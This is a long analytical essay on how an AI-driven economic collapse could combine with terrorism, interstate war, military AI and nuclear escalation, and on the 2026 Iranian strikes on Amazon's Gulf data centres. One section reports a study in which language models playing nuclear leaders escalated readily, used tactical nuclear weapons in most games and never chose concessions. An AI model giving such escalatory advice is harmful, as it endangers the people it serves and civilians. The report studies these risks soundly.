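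Specialists could also lose their jobs. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its scientists could turn to the United States and Europe for work or funding, because those economies were healthy and their governments were willing to pay. If AI were replacing researchers everywhere at once, there might be no foreign employers or governments able to support them.

Laid-off biologists have the hands-on experience that Aum lacked and that chatbots failed to give most of the novices in the trial. One of them could help a terrorist group more than any chatbot of 2025. Nearly all of them would refuse, but a group needs only one or two, so the average opinion in a survey is a poor measure of the risk.

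Terrorists could steal equipment from abandoned laboratories, or buy it cheaply when an institute closes, but many biological samples spoil when the power fails and the freezers warm up. Uranium needs no refrigeration, which is one reason the Soviet collapse remained dangerous for so long.

### Would a collapse deprive terrorists too?

A collapse could also take away resources that terrorists need. Aum raised its money in a rich country and depended on suppliers and reliable electricity. It could hardly have run the same programme in Albania in 1997, where many factories stopped and recorded imports fell by more than a quarter. Terrorists without an internet connection also couldn't use chatbots that run on a company's computers.

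This objection is strong for biological weapons but weak for guns, which become cheaper in a collapse. It is also weaker if only some countries collapse. Aum kept its money and laboratories in Japan and looked for weapons to buy in Russia. The most dangerous case for other countries may therefore be a failed state within reach of a working economy, rather than a worldwide collapse.

For ordinary terrorist groups, the benefit of weak policing seems to outweigh the harm from shortages. Khusrav Gaibulloev, James Piazza and Todd Sandler found that terrorist groups survive longer in weak states, using a method meant to rule out that the groups had caused the weakness. Kempkey and colleagues cite this result, which covers survival but not the ability to carry out a catastrophic attack.

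Police can also keep working in a country in serious trouble. In 2015 a French extremist went to Ukraine, then at war in the east, and offered a serviceman €16,000 for rifles, rocket launchers and explosives. The serviceman told the security service, which let the sale go ahead and arrested the buyer at the Polish border in 2016. The buyer had planned 15 attacks in France. If the serviceman had gone unpaid for five months, he might have taken the money and said nothing.

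An invented example shows when the effects of AI and collapse would multiply. Suppose an ambitious attack succeeds only if the group has the skill (a 20% chance), gets the materials (20%) and avoids the police (25%). The chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%. Suppose also that AI doubles the chance of having the skill, and that the collapse takes one of three forms:

| | Without AI | With AI |
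|---|---|---|
| No collapse | 1% | 2% |
| Collapse doubles the chances of getting materials and avoiding the police | 4% | 8% |
| Collapse halves the chance of getting materials but doubles that of avoiding the police | 1% | 2% |
| Collapse lets the group hire a specialist, which raises the chance of having the skill to 80% | 4% | 4% |

In the second row, AI and the collapse remove different obstacles, so together they make success eight times as likely. In the third row, the shortages cancel out the weaker policing. In the last row, the specialist already knows what the chatbot could teach, so AI adds nothing.

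The collapse matters a great deal for terrorism with guns, while AI hardly matters. The effects of the collapse and AI could well multiply for drones, since AI can replace a pilot's skill and terrorists can get the hardware from a disintegrating army. The combined effect for biological weapons depends on whether terrorists can still find a working laboratory.

### Severity

AI could make a successful attack more harmful by letting one person control many drones or by helping someone develop a worse pathogen. Kempkey and colleagues consider such an increase in harm unlikely in the near term but possible later. An economic collapse is more likely to make attacks more harmful, because it could weaken the hospitals and emergency services that save lives after an attack.

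The Tokyo subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). If poor treatment had killed one in a hundred of the injured, another 55 people would have died, more than four times the actual toll. Still, a chemical attack can harm only the people it reaches, and a weak government would increase that number somewhat, but not without limit.

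A contagious disease is different because each case can cause more. Suppose an attack infects 100 people, and each infected person passes the disease to an average of R others. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after a total of:

100 ÷ (1 − R)

If a good public health response holds R at 0.8, the total is 500 cases. If AI helped the attackers produce a pathogen that spread 10% more easily, R would be 0.88 and the total about 830. A response that was 10% less effective would have the same effect. With both changes, R would be 0.968 and the total about 3,100. Each change alone would raise the number of cases by about two-thirds, but together they would make the outbreak more than six times as large. If R rose above 1, the outbreak would keep growing until people changed their behaviour or became immune.

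AI and collapse interact more strongly here than at any other step from plot to casualties, but the AI part is hypothetical, since no terrorist is known to have used AI to make a disease spread more easily. A collapse could also slow an outbreak if people travelled less, or speed it up if families crowded into shared homes.

A country's response can greatly affect how far a disease spreads. In 2014 Ebola reached both Liberia, whose health system had never recovered from civil war, and Nigeria, where officials quickly traced nearly everyone the first patient had met. Liberia had more than 10,000 cases, and Nigeria had 20.

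## Whether economic shock and AI together make war between states more likely

A government that attacks another country needs soldiers who will fight, money to supply them and a reason to think war is better than a deal. An economic collapse could provide the reason but take away the money, so it could make war between states either more or less likely.

An economic slump could lead to war if a leader wants to distract an angry public, if a country has lost vital trade or expects to lose it, or if a government fears its country will grow weaker. AI could add most to that fear, because a country that falls behind in AI may expect never to catch up.

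### Leaders who want a foreign quarrel

A diversionary war is one a leader starts to hold on to power at home. A foreign enemy may unite the public and give the government an excuse to silence its critics. The usual example is Argentina in 1982, where the military government faced inflation over 100% and large protests just before it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain.

Some statistics support the idea. *Economic slowdowns and international conflict* examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that a state was more likely to start a military conflict when its economic growth slowed. When an autocracy attacked a democracy, it tended to choose a trade partner too dependent on it to retaliate harshly. But political unrest did not make states more likely to choose such partners, which is odd if their leaders were looking for an easy way to calm unrest at home. Datasets of this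 kind usually count border clashes and shows of force as well as wars.

Other evidence points the other way. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, notes that two decades of statistical tests produced mixed and often contradictory results, so he examined two cases that the theory should explain easily, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. He concluded that threats from abroad and bargaining over disputed territory explained both decisions better than unrest at home did. Researchers have also studied changes in US interest rates that the Federal Reserve's own forecasts did not explain, because these changes affect the economy but probably have nothing to do with foreign crises. They found no sign that presidents responded to the resulting slumps by starting conflicts, though they acknowledged that their data might be too weak to show an effect.

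One possible reason for the disagreement is that other countries anticipate the risk and avoid confrontation. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* found qualified support for this among rivals of the United States, which avoid giving it a pretext for using force when its president is in difficulty at home. The risk of conflict may also not rise steadily with unrest. Zhang's *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis*, which used data mainly from the Americas between 1962 and 2001, found that countries with moderate unrest were the most likely to start a conflict. If this holds more widely, a deep recession might be more dangerous to a country's neighbours than a full collapse, in which the government is occupied with its own survival.

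A ruined state may also be unable to pay for a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that governments more often go to war when their economies are growing, because full treasuries make them confident of winning. An AI-driven collapse could weaken this restraint if firms replace workers with AI while total output stays high, because a government that can tax the AI companies would face an angry public but still have enough money for an army. An AI investment bust would also leave the public angry, but the government would have much less money to spend on war.

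### Lost trade and the fear of losing it

Countries that trade heavily with each other have a lot to lose by fighting. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that this keeps the peace only while both sides expect the trade to continue. When a country expects a rival to cut off its trade, heavy dependence on that trade makes war more likely. A country that depends on foreign oil, for example, may decide to seize what it needs while it still can.

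Japan is the clearest case. World trade lost about two-thirds of its dollar value between 1929 and 1933, and American demand for Japanese silk collapsed. Japanese army officers seized Manchuria in 1931, partly for its coal, iron and farmland. By 1941 Japan was buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off sales that summer in response to Japan's expansion in Asia. Japan had less than two years' supply in reserve and attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

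Germany fits the theory less well. The Depression helped bring Hitler to power, but he had written about conquering land in the east years before it began, and by the time he invaded Poland in 1939 Germany was short of workers. The slump also weakened the countries that might have stopped him. Britain and France put off rearming, and the US Congress passed laws to keep the country out of foreign wars. A worldwide depression can therefore make war more likely even if it makes most countries less willing to fight.

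Advanced chips could play the role that oil did for Japan. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. By Copeland's reasoning, a country that expects to lose access permanently has more reason to fight than one that expects the restrictions to ease. But captured chip factories would be harder to use than the oil wells Japan captured in South-East Asia, because they would soon stop running without foreign machines, materials and engineers.

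AI could also destroy trade without any country blocking it. In Citrini's scenario, India loses its IT exports because foreign clients need fewer programmers. Conquering another country would not bring those clients back.

### Why a declining state might attack first

War destroys things that both sides want, so they would normally do better to agree on a division that reflects their strength without fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason governments sometimes fail to do this is the commitment problem, an idea Robert Powell later developed. A rising country can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. Its declining rival may then choose a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

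Suppose two countries, one of them declining, are in dispute over something worth 1. The declining country would win a war now with probability p, and a war later with the lower probability p'. Fighting would reduce its payoff by c and its rival's by k. It gives the future a weight d, between 0 and 1. If it fights now and the winner keeps everything for good, its expected payoff is p − c.

If it waits, this is the best it can hope for:

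1. For now, the rival gives up everything to avoid a war. The present has a weight of 1 − d, so this is worth 1 − d.
2. Later, the rival could fight and expect 1 − p' − k, so it will not accept less than that. The declining country gets at most the rest, p' + k, which has a weight of d.

The declining country therefore attacks, even if its rival is as generous as it can be today, when:

p − c > (1 − d) + d(p' + k)

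For example, let p = 0.7, c = k = 0.1 and d = 0.9. War now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60. If the country expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, peace is worth 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.46, so it attacks. If it expects the chance to fall only to 0.5, peace is worth 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.64, so it waits. It attacks if it expects p', its later chance of winning, to be below about 0.46.

Leaders who care less about the future have less reason to start a preventive war. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and p' is 0.3, peace is worth 0.64 and the country waits. A president who expects to lose office within a year might therefore be tempted by a diversionary war but leave the long-term decline to a successor.

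### How a rival's AI and a slump at home could add up

A rival's lead in AI lowers p' if it will bring the rival better weapons, or faster growth to pay for them. A slump at home lowers p' if the country can no longer afford to keep up. Suppose that p' would be 0.6 without either of these, and that each of them lowers it by 0.1:

| | p' | Value of war now | Value of peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
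| Neither | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 | Peace |
| Rival leads in AI | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Peace |
| Slump at home | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Peace |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | War |
| Both, and the slump also lowers p to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Peace |

The country accepts either a rival's AI lead or a slump alone, but it attacks if it faces both. If the slump also weakens its army immediately, however, the country has lost its chance to win and stays at peace.

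The risk of war therefore depends on how soon the economic damage weakens the military. Tanks and aircraft last for decades, so a country can stay strong for some years after it stops paying for research, and it is most likely to attack in those years. If the government stops paying its soldiers or buying fuel, the danger that it will start a preventive war may pass quickly, though a neighbour might then attack it. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, soon after a revolution had thrown Iran's army into disorder.

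The risk of war also depends on who suffers the slump. If an AI investment bust stops the rival's projects, p' rises and the motive for war weakens. If every country becomes poorer at the same rate, p' may not change. The worst case in this model is that AI puts a country's workers out of work while a foreign rival owns the AI and collects the profits.

The model's numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much a lead in AI changes the odds of winning a war. The model also assumes that victory settles a dispute permanently, but the war between Iraq and Iran lasted eight years and settled almost nothing.

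### Nuclear weapons and beliefs about AI

Nuclear weapons make war far more damaging to both sides. If c and k are both 0.5, war now is worth at most 0.5, even to a country that is certain to win. Peace is worth at least 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55, even to a country that expects to have no chance of winning a later war, so no decline is steep enough to make an attack worthwhile.

Fearon himself takes a similar view of AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. He doubts that AGI would let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike, because nobody could rehearse such an attack. The enemy could also use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its computers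 from outside networks. He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from the technology. A president who wrongly thinks p' is about to collapse has the same motive to attack as one who is right. If he also thinks AI will soon let his rival disarm him, he will expect a later war to do the rival little harm. That lowers his estimate of k as well and makes waiting look even worse.

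The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far ahead anyone else is, so a quick and open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on the race being open, but countries that fear a preventive attack have a strong reason to hide their progress.

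A country that was briefly ahead might also go to war to keep its advantage, attacking before the rest of the world caught up. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider this motive alongside the wish to deny AGI to a rival.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

A country that fears a rival's AI could sabotage that AI instead of starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments will do this and that the threat of it could keep the peace. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

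Wildeford summarises their argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. It begins with the claim that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could use it to build even better systems and dominate the world. Its rivals would be in danger whether it kept or lost control of the AI. They would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling the training of a model or, if that failed, by attacking data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

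The preventive-war model shows why this could work. In the table above, a country that faces both a slump and a rival's AI lead expects a p' of 0.4 and attacks. If it could raise p' to 0.5 by sabotaging the rival's project, it would no longer want a war. But the rival might treat the sabotage as an act of war and retaliate.

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the threat would be both unconvincing and dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes several objections, some of them from an earlier commentary that he wrote with two colleagues (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025):

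- The United States and China each have hundreds of sites that matter to AI, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons.
- There is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".
- A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could stop them from striking at all, so the threat might encourage it to hurry.
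- Peace in the Cold War rested on the fact that neither side could gain from striking first. MAIM would instead have both sides permanently ready to strike first.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to see how close their rivals were to superintelligence. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but a lab can improve its training methods without changing how its building looks from outside.

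Defenders of MAIM reply to critics that it is a form of self-defence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is a proportionate way to keep a balance of power. It accepts that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but predicts that opinions will change, as they did about nuclear deterrence. This answers the moral objection better than the practical one, because even a justified attack can still start a war by mistake.

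Much of the dispute is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so no country would suddenly become helpless. If he is right, p' falls slowly and governments have time to respond. He proposes that the two countries make their own AI projects harder to destroy and promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. But an economic collapse could undermine this approach, because a country that has stopped investing in AI may fall behind quickly even if the technology improves slowly.

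### How military AI could turn a crisis into a nuclear war

Most crises between governments end without a war. Once one has begun, military AI could make it harder to stop, with the worst results if nuclear weapons are involved. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe six routes by which AI could lead to nuclear escalation:

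- Automated decisions. A government could let AI choose nuclear targets or order a launch. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could launch its missiles almost automatically if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost.
- Pressure on human decisions. AI can speed up fighting and leave leaders less time to think. Leaders may also rush simply because they believe the enemy's AI is fast.
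- Failures in nearby systems. Nuclear forces depend on power grids and intelligence databases, and AI could fail in those even if no one lets it near the weapons.
- False information. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets.
- Cyberattack. AI could help hackers break into the systems that warn of an attack or carry launch orders. A country might also mistake an attack on its ordinary forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear ones.
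- Threats to hidden weapons. Cheap underwater drones could track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing them might use them first.

Some of these routes lead to a war that a government chooses because it thinks it can win, and others to a war that neither side wants. In the second kind, a commander may act on false information, a machine may malfunction, or a third party may trick two countries into fighting each other. Maas and colleagues call this last case catalytic escalation, and it is one way terrorists without nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war.

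Shortening the time for military decisions is dangerous because people use that time to notice mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had set it off. A faster system might have left him no time to doubt the warning, though better software might also have distinguished the sunlight from missiles.

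Similar AI systems can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a country has two warning systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm during a crisis. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 1 million. If both use the same AI model and half of their false alarms come from a flaw in it that triggers both, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. An officer who treated the second alarm as independent confirmation of the first would be badly misled.

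An economic collapse could worsen several of these problems. A government short of money might replace experienced operators with software, or connect new AI to old warning systems without paying for proper tests. Maas and colleagues list ageing equipment and premature use of AI among the factors that determine the risk.

The six routes are still mostly hypothetical. Maas and colleagues found few governments interested in automating nuclear launches. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement applies only to the first route.

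Maas and colleagues report that the US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They also cite research suggesting that smoke from 100 nuclear explosions over cities would cut US and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20–40% for five years. This could put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists still dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. A country whose people had already lost their incomes would be less able to survive such a food shortage.

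### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officers already use language models to summarise intelligence and compare plans, so it matters how these models handle escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

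On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened by accident.

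The models escalated readily:

- At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.
- In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, or went further.
- All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one of them, and accidents turned two less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into the others.
- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.
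- After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. If the pattern is real, a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline could give much more aggressive advice in a crisis, when time is short. Payne warns that the deadlines came with stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, which may explain part of the change.

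The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. Whichever side acted more forcefully on a turn generally gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. The models had no population to feed and no generals who might refuse orders. Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models talked about acting before the balance of power shifted. But the instructions for those games said that the opportunity might not come again, so this is very weak evidence that AI advisers would favour preventive war.

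Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models, of which companies have since released several generations, may behave differently. No people played the same game for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. These results are a good reason to test a model under time pressure before a military staff relies on it, but they do not give the probability of a nuclear war, since nobody is proposing to let such models decide whether to start one.

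### AI targeting in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Most public evidence from recent wars is about software that suggests targets to people. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, flags a Russian target roughly every 50 seconds. Spotting a vehicle in drone footage is much easier than deciding whether to attack it, but no commander could personally examine every suggestion at that rate.

Accounts differ on how carefully people checked targets in the Gaza war, which continued into 2025. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently.

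The United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran, during which Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, confirmed in March that AI tools were helping them sift through large amounts of data, and said that people made the final decisions about what to hit. The military reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That pace does not prove that AI sped up the strikes, because the United States and its allies flew about 1,700 air missions against Iraq in a single day in March 2003, without modern AI.

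There is less evidence of weapons that choose their own targets. Maas and colleagues cite a 2021 United Nations report suggesting that a Turkish-made drone attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. Such reports are hard to confirm because a drone can often work with or without an operator, and the wreckage looks the same either way.

Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms of these weapons could soon kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. One of their reasons was a 2019 forecast that the world's armies would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year, most of them small, so the number of drones is no longer much of an obstacle. But most of these drones have a short range and still need a pilot, and a country that wanted to destroy cities would probably use missiles.

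If machines replace soldiers, leaders may find it easier to start a war. In the preventive-war example, a country with a p' of 0.5 stays at peace because war is worth 0.60 and peace 0.64. If automation halves each side's losses from war, from 0.1 to 0.05, war is worth 0.65 and peace about 0.60, so the country attacks. The war in Ukraine gives little support to the idea that drones keep losses low. Both armies use them in huge numbers and have still lost very large numbers of soldiers.

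## How war could damage an economy that depends on AI

A war could cause an economic collapse as well as result from one. Wars have long ruined economies by wrecking factories and cutting off trade. An economy that relies on AI could also lose its data centres and the chips and electricity they need. Until 2026, no enemy had bombed the data centres of a large cloud company, which rents computing power to thousands of other organisations.

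### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4.30 the next afternoon, "objects" struck one of the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Amazon's first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, described sparks and a fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators.

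Amazon confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cited a Reuters report that this was the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major US technology company.

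Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back each other up if one has a fire or loses power. AWS has three zones in the UAE, and the strikes disabled two of them at once. The usual recovery plans failed as a result, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and customers were responsible for their own backups in other countries.

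Drones disrupted AWS's data centres in Bahrain again later in March, and in April a second zone failed, which took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. On 30 April Amazon told customers to rebuild their systems from backups held elsewhere and said that repairs would take several months, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*.

After a ceasefire, fighting resumed in July. On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that nobody else had confirmed the strike. A week later, independent satellite images showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar (OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). The Bahraini telecoms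 company Batelco runs the Askar site and hosts Amazon Web Services equipment there, ICT Business reported. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded hits on Askar on 18 and 21 July and on Zallaq on 22 and 24 July, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026).

The independent images do not show how severe the damage was (Drecksler, 2026, *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*). They support Iran's claim that it hit the sites, but not its claim that it destroyed them. The July strikes cannot have caused the outage in Bahrain, which had begun months earlier. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the UAE denied this (Ground News, *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*).

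A few cheap Iranian drones caused an outage of more than six months at Amazon's data centers and a permanent loss of data. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover any data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The company admitted in a statement that the damage had exceeded what it had designed its AWS services to withstand (Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

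### Were the data centres lawful targets?

Under the law of war, an attacker may target a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with that advantage. A data centre that serves both an army and a bank can qualify as a military target, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to the bank's customers.

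Iran said that it attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. Amazon would not comment, but the general claim that it supports the military is well founded. The Pentagon buys computing from commercial cloud companies, and several news organisations reported that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war. Kahn found no evidence either way about whether the strikes interrupted any US military computing.

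The missing evidence matters because the law applies to each building separately, and a company's contract with an army does not make all of the company's property a lawful target. AWS keeps separate regions inside the United States for secret government work, so the damaged sites may have had little to do with the fighting. Iran also described the July attack as retaliation for a US strike on a nuclear power plant under construction, which weakens its legal case because revenge is not a military advantage.

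The US government takes a broader view of lawful targets than most of its allies. It accepts attacks on industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as an oil industry whose exports pay for weapons. By that standard, Iran could more easily justify striking a company that sells computing to the Pentagon.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the responsibility on Washington, which required Gulf companies to drop Chinese technology in return for American chips and then used the same commercial cloud for war. This explains well why Iran saw the sites as enemy property, but it does not make the strikes lawful. The strikes also showed other governments that an attacker can shut down a cloud region with drones.

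### Most customers moved, and Amazon kept growing

Amazon said most customers in both places were able to resume work in other AWS regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It did not say how many customers could not, or what they lost. A small firm whose only accounts were in Bahrain could have gone out of business without being mentioned in the news.

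The strikes barely hurt Amazon. Its cloud business, AWS, took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the company planned to invest $220 billion that year. Reports of the strikes describe failed payments and lost files, but no bank failures or financial panic. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil cost more than $100 a barrel by 9 March, so it would be very hard to separate any effect of the data centre strikes on Gulf economies from the effect of the rest of the war.

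Ukraine had already shown that moving computer systems abroad can work in wartime. In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament let public bodies store data abroad. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its systems to foreign cloud servers in less than two months. But it still had working computers to copy from. A company that loses data in an attack can restore it elsewhere only if it made a copy beforehand, and some governments require banks to keep their customers' data inside the country.

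Moving also requires spare computers somewhere else. The Gulf regions were a small part of Amazon's network, so the rest could absorb their work. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, who heads an Amazon partner company, as saying that computing capacity for AI was already scarce in September 2026. If an attack destroyed a much larger share of the world's AI computers, customers might have nowhere to move their work.

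A simple formula gives the share of a year's output that an economy would lose:

Loss = a × b × (1 − m) × t

The share of a year's output lost is a × b × (1 − m) × t, where a is the share of output that comes from organisations relying on the damaged computers, b is the share of their output that stops without those computers, m is the share of the work that can move elsewhere, and t is the length of the outage in years. In an invented example, organisations that produce 10% of output rely on the computers, half of their output stops, 80% of the work moves and the outage lasts six months. The loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5% of a year's output.

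Suppose that, a few years later, the share relying on the computers has tripled to 30%, and other data centres are so full that only half of the work can move. The same outage would then cost 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.75%, more than a typical recession. Firms that have replaced their staff with AI would also have a higher b, because a bank that has dismissed its loan officers cannot quickly go back to handling applications by hand. The Gulf case is therefore reassuring about an economy that uses some AI and can move that work elsewhere, but much less so about one that depends on AI for most office work.

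### What happened to the Gulf's AI projects

The largest project at risk was a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, are partners in its first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the site, which is near an air base that hosts US troops.

By September, the UAE was likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country instead of building it in one place, according to sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and missile interceptors, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going to plan. The sources could not say how much the changes would cost or how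 long they would take.

Other reports differ on whether the project had stalled. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In September, the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that work in Abu Dhabi was continuing, and that the Saudi company Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres and still planned more than 6 gigawatts. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete in December, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

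The war has changed the design of the campus, but it has not ended the Gulf's AI boom. A missing lease could also have other causes, such as a dispute over price. The later phases are a better test of investors' confidence than the first, because much of the first phase's funding was already committed when the war began.

### Chips, cloud companies, cables and power

An attacker can do more damage when many users depend on the same few suppliers. AI is unusually concentrated at several stages:

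- Chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.
- Cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 60% of the world market between them. In October 2025 a software fault in one AWS region, in Virginia, disrupted banks, messaging apps and thousands of other services for most of a day.
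- Cables. Seventeen undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, Kahn reports. In March 2026 both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were within reach of the fighting.
- Power. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Large transformers often take two years or more to replace.

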